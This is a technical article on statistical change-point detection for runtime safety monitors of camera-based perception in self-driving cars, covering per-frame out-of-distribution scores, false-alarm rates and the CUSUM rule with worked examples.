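# Detecting change points in camera streams to monitor the safety of autonomous vehicles

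## Camera streams, change points and the monitor's task

Change-point detection uses statistical methods to find when the process behind a series of observations changes. In a self-driving car, the observations are camera images, and the monitor should warn when they no longer resemble the images engineers used to train the car's neural networks. Factories have long used such methods for quality control. Video is harder to monitor because each frame consists of thousands of pixel values and successive frames are nearly identical.

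Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, reproduced the problem in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car about 100 m ahead. Twenty times a second, a neural network estimated the distance to the obstacle from the camera image, and a controller set the braking force from that distance and the car's speed. In one run, the rain was no heavier than in the training images, and the car started 97.56 m away and stopped after seven seconds, 1.98 m short of the other car. In another run, the rain kept getting heavier, and after two seconds it was heavier than any in the training images. The error in the estimated distance, which had averaged 0.56 m in testing, rose to almost 11 m. The controller used this estimate and failed to stop the car before it hit the one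 in front.

The rain in these runs affected only the camera images, not the tyres or brakes, so the fault lay entirely in the network's estimates. The output did not reveal the fault, because the network's last layer has a single unit that produces a distance, and an estimate that is 11 m out has the same form as one that is half a metre out. A confidence score would not reliably reveal it either, since neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025).

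### The learned component and the monitor beside it

The distance estimator is a learned component, a trained neural network that does one job inside the driving system. Other learned components detect pedestrians or steer directly from images. Engineers train such a component on examples (8,160 images in this case) instead of writing its rules, then measure its error on other images. The rain setting in the training images ranged from 0 to 20 on a scale that runs to 100. The 0.56 m error is therefore an average over one particular distribution of images. The test did not measure the error at a rain setting of 40, where it could be small or could be 11 m.

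A runtime monitor is a separate part of the system that checks during the drive whether a safety property still holds and triggers a corrective action if it does not. Engineers try to keep monitors simple so that they are more reliable than the thing they check. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the older kind of monitor with a factory robot. The monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. This works because the laser measures distance directly. With a camera, a learned component estimates the distance, so the monitor has to check whether that estimate is reliable. One way is to watch the incoming images. When they stop looking like the training images, the monitor raises an alarm, and the car can switch to another controller or call on a human.

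A car's monitor can detect a problem too late to prevent a crash. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name, as TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* explains. Tesla designed the system to recognise impaired camera visibility and alert the driver. In the nine crashes that the agency reviewed, one of which killed a pedestrian, the system failed to detect the impairment, or to give an alert, until immediately before the crash, according to a report quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla updated the function after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.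 These crashes are not evidence for or against any particular statistical method, but they show that failures like the one in the simulator also happen on the road.

### The change-point model

A camera stream is the sequence of frames from the vehicle's camera in time order, $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$, treated as a time series whose values happen to be images. The seven-second run above is a series of 140 frames. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the standard model for a change in such a series:

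$$X_n \sim f \ \text{ for } n < \gamma, \qquad X_n \sim g \ \text{ for } n \ge \gamma.$$

Frames follow the distribution $f$ until the change point $\gamma$ and the distribution $g$ from then on. The change point is unknown, and $\gamma$ is infinite if the distribution never changes. The basic model also assumes that the observations are independent. Frames a twentieth of a second apart are not, which causes much of the difficulty in applying the theory to cars. In addition, nobody can write down $f$ or $g$ for photographs of roads. Engineers have a large sample from $f$ but usually nothing from $g$.

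An alarm, in this theory, is a stopping time, which is a random time $\tau$ such that, for every $n$, the frames $X_1, \dots, X_n$ alone determine whether $\tau = n$. "Raise the alarm at the first frame where the running total exceeds 10" defines a stopping time. "Raise the alarm at the last dry frame before the rain" does not, because that frame can only be identified afterwards. If $\tau$ falls before $\gamma$, the alarm is false, and if it falls later, the detection delay is $\tau - \gamma$. A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but longer delays. A score for each single frame does not define a stopping time, because it does not include a rule for when to raise the alarm. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) observes that most deep-learning detectors lack such a rule.

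### Changed compared with what?

The model does not specify which distribution $f$ is. Cai and Koutsoukos took it to be the distribution of their training data. In addition to the 8,160 training images, they collected 2,040 more under the same conditions as a calibration set, and their detector compares each new frame with this set.

Other designs compare new observations with recent ones. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), which deals with vehicle data other than camera images, compares two consecutive windows of observations, feature by feature, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (a standard test of whether two samples come from one distribution). In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) train a small network to look at two samples in random order and predict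 which is more recent. If nothing has changed, the order carries no information and the network will be right half the time, however well it is trained, so consistently correct predictions indicate a change.

The monitor can compare current images with the training data, to test whether the learned component's measured accuracy still applies, or with recent images, to test whether conditions have changed. These two tests can give opposite results. The table shows the results expected from an ideal detector of each kind.

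| Situation | Reference: training data | Reference: recent past |
|---|---|---|
| The drive begins in rain heavier than any in training | Alarm at once | No alarm |
| The car passes from sun into shade, both common in training | No alarm | Alarm |
| A sudden downpour exceeds the training range | Alarm, which persists | Alarm, which lapses once the older window also contains rain |
| Rain thickens slowly past the training range | Alarm after the rain leaves the range | Possibly none |

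In the CARLA runs (last row), the rain setting rose by 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so two adjacent windows of ten frames differ by only 1 to 5 points on the 100-point scale. The change point also depends on the reference. Relative to the recent past, it is the moment the rain began to strengthen, between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into the drive. Cai and Koutsoukos instead measure the delay from the moment the rain setting passes 20, where the training range ends. The delays of two detectors are comparable only if both are measured from the same event.

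For a learned component, the training data seem to be the better reference, because engineers measured its accuracy on them. A monitor that uses the recent past instead doesn't need access to the training images. The recent past also suits other purposes, such as that of the connected-vehicle system, which retrains itself continually. A false alarm makes this system discard stored experience unnecessarily, so it raises a drift alarm only when three different tests agree, and accepts a brief delay as a result. A car approaching a stationary obstacle can tolerate less delay.

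### Sources and shapes of change

Engineers sort changes by source mainly because the remedy depends on it. A camera can blur, develop faulty pixels or shake on a worn mounting, and then a backup sensor may help. Conditions can also go beyond what the designers expected, with thicker fog, a lower sun or a night drive for a network trained on daytime images. The place can change too. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout differ. A backup camera does not help with a change of place. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) presents a detector that distinguishes sensor degradation from a change in the environment. On a camera-equipped robot of the kind researchers use to imitate spacecraft,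 the detector flagged a changed environment after about 18 time steps, compared with about 58 for an older method.

Other road users can also change their behaviour while the images still look ordinary. When traffic gets denser or drivers in a new city yield differently, a network that predicts their paths can start to make errors. A monitor that checks images one at a time may find little evidence of the change. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring* uses the sequence of prediction errors instead.

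Attacks differ from other sources of change because an attacker chooses the change for its effect. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 simulated drives in which black lines painted on the road were meant to make a self-steering network steer off course, and the car crashed in 69 of them. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105, which is impressive, but the lines were designed to fool only the steering network. They name an attack on both the controller and the detector as an open problem, and Ferreira and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to get past general-purpose monitors.

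The shape of a change matters as much to the statistics. The formula with one $\gamma$ describes an abrupt and lasting change, such as a lens that cracks. Rain that builds up over four seconds has no single $\gamma$. It produces a series of slightly different distributions, and the modeller must decide which point counts as the change. Some changes are slower still. Luo and colleagues consider aircraft that taxi down the same runways day after day while their sensors degrade and the light shifts, and they treat each episode (one complete taxiing run) as a single observation. They also argue for monitoring the inputs rather than just counting failures, because a bolt can loosen for months and still work until it falls out, and a record of successes would not reveal the loosening.

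Some changes are temporary, and $f$ returns. In one of the uneventful CARLA runs, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the detector's network could not reproduce accurately, and the evidence of change rose briefly, then fell once the car had passed the sign. Whether this counts as a change is partly a matter of definition. Luo and colleagues hold that one strange observation can never settle the question, because a shifted distribution and a rare event from the old one look the same until more data arrive. They therefore state that their method is not for emergency interventions within an episode. A monitor for a braking car cannot wait for the next episode, so it has to gather the extra data from the next few frames.

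### Online detection and finished recordings

Everything so far concerns online detection, in which frames arrive one by one and the alarm must go off during the drive. Offline detection locates changes in a finished recording. Xie and colleagues treat the two as separate lines of research, although it can be tempting to use software written for one to do the other.

*Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024) describes an entry to COOOL (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label), a competition built on more than 200 dashcam videos of hazards such as kangaroos, fallen branches and smoke. One task was to find the frame at which the driver reacts by braking or swerving. The team reduced each video to two signals, the total area of the rectangles around the objects in view, which grows as the car nears a hazard, and the average motion of the pixels between frames,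 which drops when the car stops. They then applied kernel change-point detection, which uses a kernel function to measure the similarity between moments and cuts the recording into segments that are each as uniform as possible. They set the number of changes to four after preliminary experiments and took the first as the driver's reaction. Their entry as a whole came second among 32 teams.

This is a sensible solution to the competition task, but it would fail as a monitor, for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. The team scaled the area signal over the entire video, including the part after the hazard, so the position of the first cut depends on later frames and is not a stopping time. The method is also set to find four changes, so it finds four even on a drive where nothing happens. The rectangles came with the dataset, whereas a car would need a learned component to draw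 them. Picek and colleagues say that real-time use calls for a version in which the number of changes is unknown and each extra cut incurs a penalty. That would at least partly solve the problem with uneventful drives, but the optimisation would still need a complete recording. Offline methods are useful in this field for dating the changes in logged drives, where frames from both sides of the change are available.

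### One safeguard among several

Hodge and colleagues review out-of-distribution detection, the wider family of methods for recognising inputs unlike the training data, from the standpoint of safety assurance, the work of assembling evidence that a system is acceptably safe. They start from the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers make their safety claims. This domain can differ from what a network has learned, as traffic signs illustrate. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but may appear in too few training images, and the network may fail to learn even a sign that the training images do contain. Comparing inputs with the training data has a fair chance of catching the Chinese sign and some chance of catching the rare one, but hardly any of catching the sign the network failed to learn,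 because images of it closely resemble the training data. Only testing before release or checking the network's outputs would help in that case.

The review therefore recommends run-time monitoring of the images, the other sensor data, the flow of data between components, the network's response time and predictions, and whether the safety argument still holds. It also recommends that developers specify detector requirements in numbers, such as a false-positive rate at a given rate of correct detections, because "a robust detector" is too vague to test.

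Within out-of-distribution detection, Hodge and colleagues separate single anomalous inputs from shifts in the data as a whole. An anomaly triggers a safe fallback or an alert to a human. After a shift, developers collect new data, probably retrain the network and revise the safety case. The rainy drive does not fit this division very well, because heavy rain is a shift but the car needs its fallback within a second or so. A detector for that case has to draw a conclusion about a distribution from a handful of frames. Few existing tools suit this task, and Hodge and colleagues remark that most of the techniques they list for checking data ignore its order in time.

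## How sequential detection differs from scoring single frames

Most out-of-distribution detectors for images classify one image at a time. With a camera that records 20 frames a second, such a detector makes 20 decisions a second, each from a single frame. A sequential detector updates a single decision about the whole stream as frames arrive. The two can give different results even when both work perfectly, because they test different hypotheses.

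### A score, a threshold and AUROC

A per-frame detector gives each frame $x$ an out-of-distribution score $s(x)$, which is higher the less the frame resembles the training images, and flags the frame if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. The false-positive rate is the share of normal frames it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of unusual frames it flags. Lowering $t$ raises both rates.

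Researchers usually compare scoring methods by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this area is the probability that a random unusual image scores higher than a random normal one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if four normal images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two unusual ones score 3 and 5, there are eight pairs to compare. The unusual image scoring 3 ranks higher in two pairs and ties in one, and the one scoring 5 ranks higher in all four, so the AUROC is 6.5/8, or 0.81. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

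This is a fair way to compare scores, but it leaves out much of what matters in a car. AUROC covers all thresholds, but a car runs with only one. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unusual frames are, and *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) warned that it is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other. If one frame in 1,000 is unusual, a detector that flags 95% of unusual frames and 5% of normal ones produces about 53 false flags for every correct one. Finally, AUROC isn't affected by the order of frames, so shuffling all the frames of a drive would leave it the same even though the shuffled drive no longer has a change point.

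### Foundation models as input monitors

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested how well per-frame scores can work on road images. They used vision foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. Such a network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The monitor learns how the features of the driving system's own training images are distributed, and treats a new image as unusual if its features are improbable under that distribution.

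The benchmark covered four foundation models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO) in several sizes, and five ways of modelling their features. The simplest measured similarity to the average training image, and the most complex used normalizing flows, neural networks that estimate probability density. Most of the training images came from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from German cities. The unusual images showed new objects, such as cargo on the road, or familiar scenes under different conditions, such as fog or darkness.

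Grounding DINO with a normalizing flow gave the best results overall. The table compares it with the largest convolutional version of CLIP, also paired with a flow. Each value is the share of unusual images that the monitor misses when its threshold flags 5% of normal images.

| Unusual images | Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | CLIP (RN50x64) |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects lost on the road | 16% | 37% |
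| Objects inserted by software | 2% | 43% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% |
| Synthetic rain | 0% | 4% |
| Real fog | 8% | 4% |
| Real night | 2% | 23% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% |

On the lost objects, Grounding DINO reached an AUROC of 0.95. The best of seven older methods, GradNorm, which uses the gradients inside a segmentation network, reached 0.80. GradNorm did about as well as Grounding DINO on dense fog and synthetic rain, but scored 0.45 on the inserted objects, which is worse than guessing.

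The two rain rows cover different conditions, so their results don't contradict each other. The synthetic rain puts drops on the lens, while the "real rain" images show wet roads after the rain has stopped, as Keser and colleagues explain in their supplement. Grounding DINO's monitor seems to react more to changes at the lens than to subtle changes in the scene. It also misses over a third of the images with light fog, so if it judges each frame alone, it may largely miss a gradual change at first.

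The scores also gave some indication of how well a network would perform. Keser and colleagues tested segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car and so on, on images from India. The networks had been trained on Cityscapes. On the quarter of the images most similar to the training data, one network's average overlap with the correct regions was 49.4%, compared with 43.6% across all the images. However, the benchmark consists of still images, so it does not measure how quickly or reliably a monitor would detect a change during a drive.

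### Two hypotheses

A per-frame detector tests the hypothesis "this frame is unlike the training images". The null hypothesis is that the single frame $X_n$ comes from $f$, the distribution of the training images. A sequential detector tests the hypothesis "the distribution producing the frames has changed". In the notation of the change-point model, it uses the frames $X_1, \dots, X_n$ to decide between

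$$H_0: \gamma = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: \gamma \le n.$$

We call these the frame hypothesis and the stream hypothesis. Neither implies the other. A single odd frame may be only a rare event. Cai and Koutsoukos also mention that the training examples may not have been independent draws from one distribution.

The two kinds of detector also have different error measures. A per-frame detector's false-positive rate is a share of frames. Engineers usually set a sequential detector's threshold by its average run length, the expected number of frames before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics* (2026) takes this approach with a stream of greyscale images. It models each image as an underlying pattern of brightness plus noise, and the change point as the moment when one pattern replaces another. Before monitoring starts,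 the method uses a reference sample of normal images to set the threshold for the desired average run length. The model suits a camera pointed at a fixed scene better than one on a moving car, where the underlying pattern changes with every frame even on an uneventful drive.

### Four cases

A single odd frame can appear without a change in the stream. The speed-limit sign in the CARLA drive is close to this case, although it stayed in view for more than one frame. It made the frame hypothesis true briefly without making the stream hypothesis true. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector that combined the last ten frames reacted less to the sign than their other detector did. They add that more training images would not remove the problem, since there will always be something new by the roadside.

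Suppose the camera freezes and keeps sending the same image of a clear road while the car drives on. Every frame looks normal, so the frame hypothesis is false for each one and a per-frame detector never raises an alarm. The stream hypothesis is true, because the distribution of images has shrunk from a varied set to a single image. This is the clearest failure of per-frame scoring, and it is dangerous because the learned component would keep reporting a clear road.

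A sequential detector may also miss a frozen camera. Cai and Koutsoukos's detector accumulates evidence only when many frames have unusually high scores. If the frozen image has a middling score, the detector receives that same score 20 times a second and the evidence never builds up. The monitor needs a signal that compares frames, such as the difference between each frame and the previous one. That difference would be exactly zero for a frozen camera, whereas a working camera still produces some noise, even at a red light.

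When heavy rain is outside the training range, both hypotheses are true, and both kinds of detector should raise an alarm. If the rain is heavy enough, a single frame may be enough to detect it, and waiting for more only delays the alarm. The sequential detector has the advantage while the rain is still building and each frame is only slightly unusual.

Suppose the car enters a tunnel, and the training images include plenty of tunnels. Each frame resembles some of them, so the frame hypothesis is false and a good per-frame detector raises no alarm. The stream hypothesis is more awkward, because the training data mix tunnels with open roads and much else, while the camera will produce only tunnels for the next minute. A detector that tests whether recent frames are a random sample of the training data will correctly find that they are not, and it will do so at every step until the car leaves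 the tunnel.

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes the same problem for a network that classifies photographs of animals. Photographs taken at night do not match a reference set that also includes daytime ones, so a test of equality raises an alarm all night and hides the changes that matter. Monitoring accuracy instead would not solve this, because it can also vary with the light in expected ways.

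Engineers often respond by making the detector less sensitive. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) proposes a more precise remedy. Engineers specify a context that may vary freely, such as the time of day, and the detector looks only for differences that the context does not explain. It then accepts a night with only wolves and owls but flags an owl in a daytime batch. For the tunnel, the context could be the light level or the car's position on a map, and the monitor would compare tunnel frames with the tunnel images in the training set. A detector that adds up per-frame scores avoids the problem more simply, because all the tunnel frames have ordinary scores, but it would also miss a camera that showed a tunnel when the car was on an open road.

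### False alarms per hour

A car that processes 20 frames a second processes 72,000 an hour. A 1% false-positive rate, which would be excellent in most image benchmarks, would therefore give 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds on average. The threshold behind the table above flags 5% of normal images, so it would give one a second. No driver would tolerate alarms this often, and a controller that brakes at each one would be unusable.

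These averages hold even though neighbouring frames are alike. The similarity affects only the timing of false alarms, which tend to come in bursts, such as ten in a row as the car passes an odd lorry, with longer quiet periods in between.

A more reasonable target would be one false alarm in ten hours of driving, or 720,000 frames. That is a false-positive rate of about 1.4 in a million. Raising the threshold alone does not achieve this, because the calibration set is too small. For each frame, Cai and Koutsoukos compute a p-value, the share of their 2,040 calibration images with a score at least as high. The smallest p-value above zero is 1/2,040, or about 0.0005, which is roughly 350 times the target. The only lower value is zero, which means the frame scored higher than every calibration image.

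Suppose the engineers choose the strictest rule and flag only frames with a p-value of zero. If a normal frame is equally likely to take any place in the ranking with the 2,040 calibration images, it will rank highest once in 2,041 times. This still produces about 35 false alarms an hour. To resolve a rate of 1.4 in a million, the engineers would need at least 720,000 calibration images. That is ten hours of video at the full frame rate, and in practice they would need much more because consecutive frames are so similar.

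Cai and Koutsoukos decided against using a single p-value because it makes the detector oversensitive. At their stricter settings, their sequential detectors raised no false alarms in 108 normal simulated drives. This is encouraging, but the drives lasted only about seven seconds each, for a total of less than 13 minutes, far too little to confirm a rate of one false alarm in ten hours.

Luo and colleagues instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm over a whole series of observations. They set this limit at 1% in their experiments, which is much stricter than 1% per frame, though each of their observations is a complete episode rather than a single frame.

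### Alarm after *k* unusual frames in a row

An engineer faced with 720 alarms an hour would probably have the system raise an alarm only after several unusual frames in a row. This simple rule is already a sequential detector. It keeps a counter $C_n$, which goes up by one when the detector flags frame $n$ and returns to zero when it does not, and raises the alarm when $C_n = k$. The decision to raise the alarm depends only on frames that have already arrived, so the alarm time is a stopping time.

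If the detector flags each normal frame independently with probability $p$, the average run length is

$$\frac{1 - p^k}{(1-p)\,p^k}$$

frames. For $p = 0.01$, this gives 100 frames, or five seconds, when $k = 1$. For $k = 2$ it gives 10,100 frames, or about eight minutes, and for $k = 3$ about a million frames, or 14 hours. Three frames take only 0.15 seconds, so the rule appears to meet the target at almost no cost.

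This calculation depends heavily on false flags being independent from frame to frame. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of normal frames, but the frame after a flagged one is also flagged 90% of the time. The 720 flagged frames in an hour then form about 72 bursts averaging ten frames, and 81% of the bursts last at least three frames. The same rule with $k = 3$ now gives about 58 false alarms an hour instead of one in 14 hours. Real video is correlated in this way, so correlation needs its own section.

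Even with independent frames, the rule discards useful evidence:

- It ignores how unusual each frame is. A score barely over the threshold counts as much as one far beyond anything in the calibration set.
- It ignores frames just below the threshold. If a lens mists over slightly and every score moves to between the 98th and 99th percentile of normal scores, a detector with a 1% threshold flags nothing, however long this lasts. Twenty independent frames in that range would be overwhelming evidence of a change.
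- It forgets everything after one ordinary frame. With $k = 10$, a stream that alternates between nine unusual frames and one ordinary one never triggers the alarm.

Counting flags within a window fixes the last of these. In the benchmark, the best monitor flagged 64% of images with light fog and 5% of normal images. If frames were independent, a window of ten would contain at least four flagged frames 97% of the time in light fog and 0.1% of the time in normal conditions. CUSUM, covered in the next section, also takes into account how strong the evidence from each frame is, and an ordinary frame lowers its running total without necessarily resetting it to zero.

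### Windows against single images

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared the two approaches on aerial photographs, with drones in mind. They trained networks to classify scenes from one collection, then tested them on the same classes of scene from two others. This shift reduced the accuracy of the smallest network, ResNet-18, from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections.

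Almansour and Tonguz tested six per-image detectors on that shift, using the same network. These detectors were fast, taking 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image, but their AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, which is only moderate separation. The other detectors used statistical tests to compare windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference set. They generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, although the Cramér–von Mises test did well even with 16 images and the Hellinger distance needed many more. Almansour and Tonguz conclude that windows generally give stronger detection but take longer to process.

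A score that is mediocre on single images can work very well when averaged over a window, as a rough calculation shows. If normal and shifted scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.73 means that the centres of the curves are about 0.87 standard deviations apart. Averaging 16 independent scores makes each curve a quarter as wide, which raises the AUROC to 0.99.

The general advantage of combining frames should carry over to driving, but the numbers should not. The aerial photographs are separate stills, and 16 consecutive frames from a car contain much less independent information than 16 such photographs. The detection rate for the window detectors also covers only windows from the shifted collections, so a detector that raised an alarm every time would score 100%. The rate therefore cannot be compared directly with an AUROC, which takes false alarms into account.

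Almansour and Tonguz exclude the time needed to fill a window from the latency figures because it depends on the application. At 20 frames a second, filling a window takes 0.8 seconds for 16 frames and 3.2 seconds for 64, far longer than the per-image detectors need to compute a score. Their windows also do not overlap, so a change in the middle of one window may go unnoticed until the next is full. A car would do better with a sliding window, which it can test again after every frame.

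### What single-frame scores do well

Per-frame scoring is still useful, mainly because it is fast. When cargo falls off a lorry ahead, the first frame that shows it may already be unusual enough to act on. A detector that needs evidence of a lasting change is unsuitable for such an event.

Per-frame scores also help an engineer find the frames to inspect. A sequential detector's alarm indicates a recent change but does not identify the frames responsible. *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (2020) therefore uses a sequential test on a classifier's confidence to detect drift, then a separate outlier method to pick out suspicious images for the user. The second step is necessary because the confidence values before and after the change overlap considerably, so many images from after the change look ordinary. Keser and colleagues identify anomalous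 images but do not try to locate the anomaly within them, partly because methods that score every pixel still produce many false positives.

Finally, a per-frame score requires no assumptions about time. It works the same way at 2 or 20 frames per second, and on frames from a single drive or a shuffled archive. A sequential detector relies on assumptions about how successive frames are related, and if the engineers get these wrong, its false-alarm rate can be far from what they expected.

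Both approaches benefit from a better score, since many sequential detectors accumulate per-frame scores, but the best scores can take a lot of computation. On a data-centre graphics card, the Grounding DINO network in the table processed 16.3 full-resolution images a second, too few for a camera recording 20 frames a second. Keser and colleagues suggest using smaller images or skipping frames. A smaller version of the network processed 26.7 images a second. Both versions missed 16% of lost objects, but the smaller one missed 20% of inserted objects, compared with 2% for the larger one.

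## Detection delay, false alarms and the CUSUM rule

Since a stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but longer delays, statisticians look for the rule with the shortest delay at a given rate of false alarms. If the distributions before and after the change are known, that rule is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory quality control.

### Average run length

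The average run length of a detector with alarm time $\tau$ is

$$\mathrm{ARL}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau],$$

where the subscript means that $\gamma = \infty$, so the distribution never changes. The false-alarm rate is its reciprocal, the number of false alarms per frame if the detector restarts after each one. The earlier target of one false alarm in ten hours is an average run length of 720,000 frames.

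A rule can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. Suppose a rule raises an alarm at the first frame if that frame's score is above the median, and otherwise at frame 1,439,999. Its average run length is 720,000 frames, yet half of all drives would begin with a false alarm. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) raises this objection to using run length as the only constraint, and adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any fixed time.

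Xie and colleagues explain that when CUSUM's threshold is high, the time to its first false alarm is close to exponentially distributed, so each frame has roughly the same small risk of a false alarm. If the average run length is ten hours, the chance of a false alarm is about 9.5% in a one-hour drive and 63% in ten hours.

### The chance of ever raising a false alarm

If the detector runs for long enough, that chance reaches 100%. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, gives a simple example. A detector that raises an alarm with probability 1/720,000 at each frame, independently, has an average run length of 720,000 frames and is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A bound on the average run length therefore does not give a bound of the form

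$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha,$$

which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Luo and colleagues use this stricter kind of limit for their series of episodes. It implies an infinite average run length, because with probability at least $1-\alpha$ the alarm never comes.

The stricter limit makes late changes harder to detect. Song describes a detector that starts a new test at every frame, each with its own small allowance for a false alarm. The allowances must add up to no more than $\alpha$, so they shrink towards zero, and a test that starts late in the drive needs very strong evidence to raise an alarm. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that for one broad class of signals, the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time of the change.

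Because drives end, a limit on the chance of a false alarm within one drive may be more useful than either of these. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) derives thresholds that set such a limit when the number of observations is known. For drives of unknown length, *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proposes a CUSUM threshold that rises logarithmically with time.

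### Measuring the delay

The expected delay depends on when the change occurs and on the frames before it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, no rule with a given average run length minimises the expected delay for every change point at once. Lorden's solution, in 1971, was to judge a rule by its worst case:

$$\mathrm{WADD}(\tau) = \sup_{\gamma \ge 1}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}\ \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[(\tau-\gamma)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\gamma-1}\big].$$

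Here $\mathbb{E}_\gamma$ is the expectation when the change occurs at frame $\gamma$, and $(\tau-\gamma)^+$ is the delay, or zero if the alarm came early. The essential supremum takes the largest expected delay over all histories of earlier frames, ignoring sets of histories with probability zero, and the outer supremum takes the largest over all change points. Pollak's later criterion also uses the worst change point but averages the delay over histories with no false alarm.

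Shiryaev's version is Bayesian. It treats the change point as a random variable $\Gamma$ with a prior distribution, usually a geometric one, in which each frame has probability $\rho$ of being the change point if the change has not yet occurred. The aim is to minimise the average delay $\mathbb{E}[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]$ while keeping the probability of a false alarm, $\mathbb{P}(\tau<\Gamma)$, below $\alpha$. The best rule tracks $p_n$, the probability that the change has already occurred given the frames so far, and raises an alarm when $p_n$ reaches a threshold. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, give the update:

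$$\tilde p = p_{n-1} + (1-p_{n-1})\rho, \qquad p_n = \frac{\tilde p\, g(X_n)}{\tilde p\, g(X_n) + (1-\tilde p) f(X_n)}.$$

An engineer can read $p_n$ directly as the chance that conditions have changed, but choosing $\rho$ is difficult. Weather records might give a reasonable value for the onset of heavy rain, but there is no obvious source for a cracked lens or an attack. Shiryaev's false-alarm probability is also an average over the prior, so it differs from both limits in the previous subsection.

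Veeravalli and Banerjee relate the three criteria using an idea due to Moustakides, in which an adversary chooses the change point to make the delay as long as possible. Lorden's criterion gives the delay if the adversary can see the frames, and Pollak's if the adversary knows only the detector's performance. In Shiryaev's version the adversary has no choice, because the prior is fixed. The timing of rain does not depend on the monitor's state, so Lorden's criterion is rather pessimistic for weather, but it is more reasonable for attacks.

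### Deriving CUSUM

Engineers would apply CUSUM to a number computed from each frame, such as an out-of-distribution score. Below, $X_n$ is the score of frame $n$, and $f$ and $g$ are its densities before and after the change.

The evidence from a single score is the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell(x) = \log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}.$$

A score that is three times as probable under $g$ as under $f$ contributes $\log 3$, or about 1.1 (all logarithms here are natural), and one that is three times as probable under $f$ contributes $-1.1$. After the change, the average contribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $g$ from $f$,

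$$D(g\|f) = \int g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

This measures the average evidence per frame and is positive unless $f$ and $g$ are the same. Before the change, the average contribution is $-D(f\|g)$, which is negative.

The running total $S_n = \ell(X_1)+\dots+\ell(X_n)$ therefore drifts down before the change and up after it. A threshold on $S_n$ itself would work badly. If normal frames contribute $-0.5$ on average, the total after an hour is about $-36{,}000$. If frames after the change contribute $+0.5$ on average, the total takes another hour to return to zero.

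Page's solution was to measure how far the total has climbed from its lowest point so far:

$$W_n = S_n - \min_{0\le k\le n} S_k.$$

There is no need to store the history. If the new total is the lowest yet, $W_n$ is zero. Otherwise the lowest point stays where it was, and $W_n$ changes by $\ell(X_n)$. Both cases fit in one line:

$$W_n = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \log\frac{g(X_n)}{f(X_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

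with an alarm at the first frame where $W_n \ge b$.

For example, suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change raises the mean to 1. Then $\ell(x) = x - 0.5$. Scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.9, 0.8 and 1.4 give $W$ values of 0, 0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.6. Because $W$ cannot fall below 0, the two ordinary frames at the start do not lower its later values.

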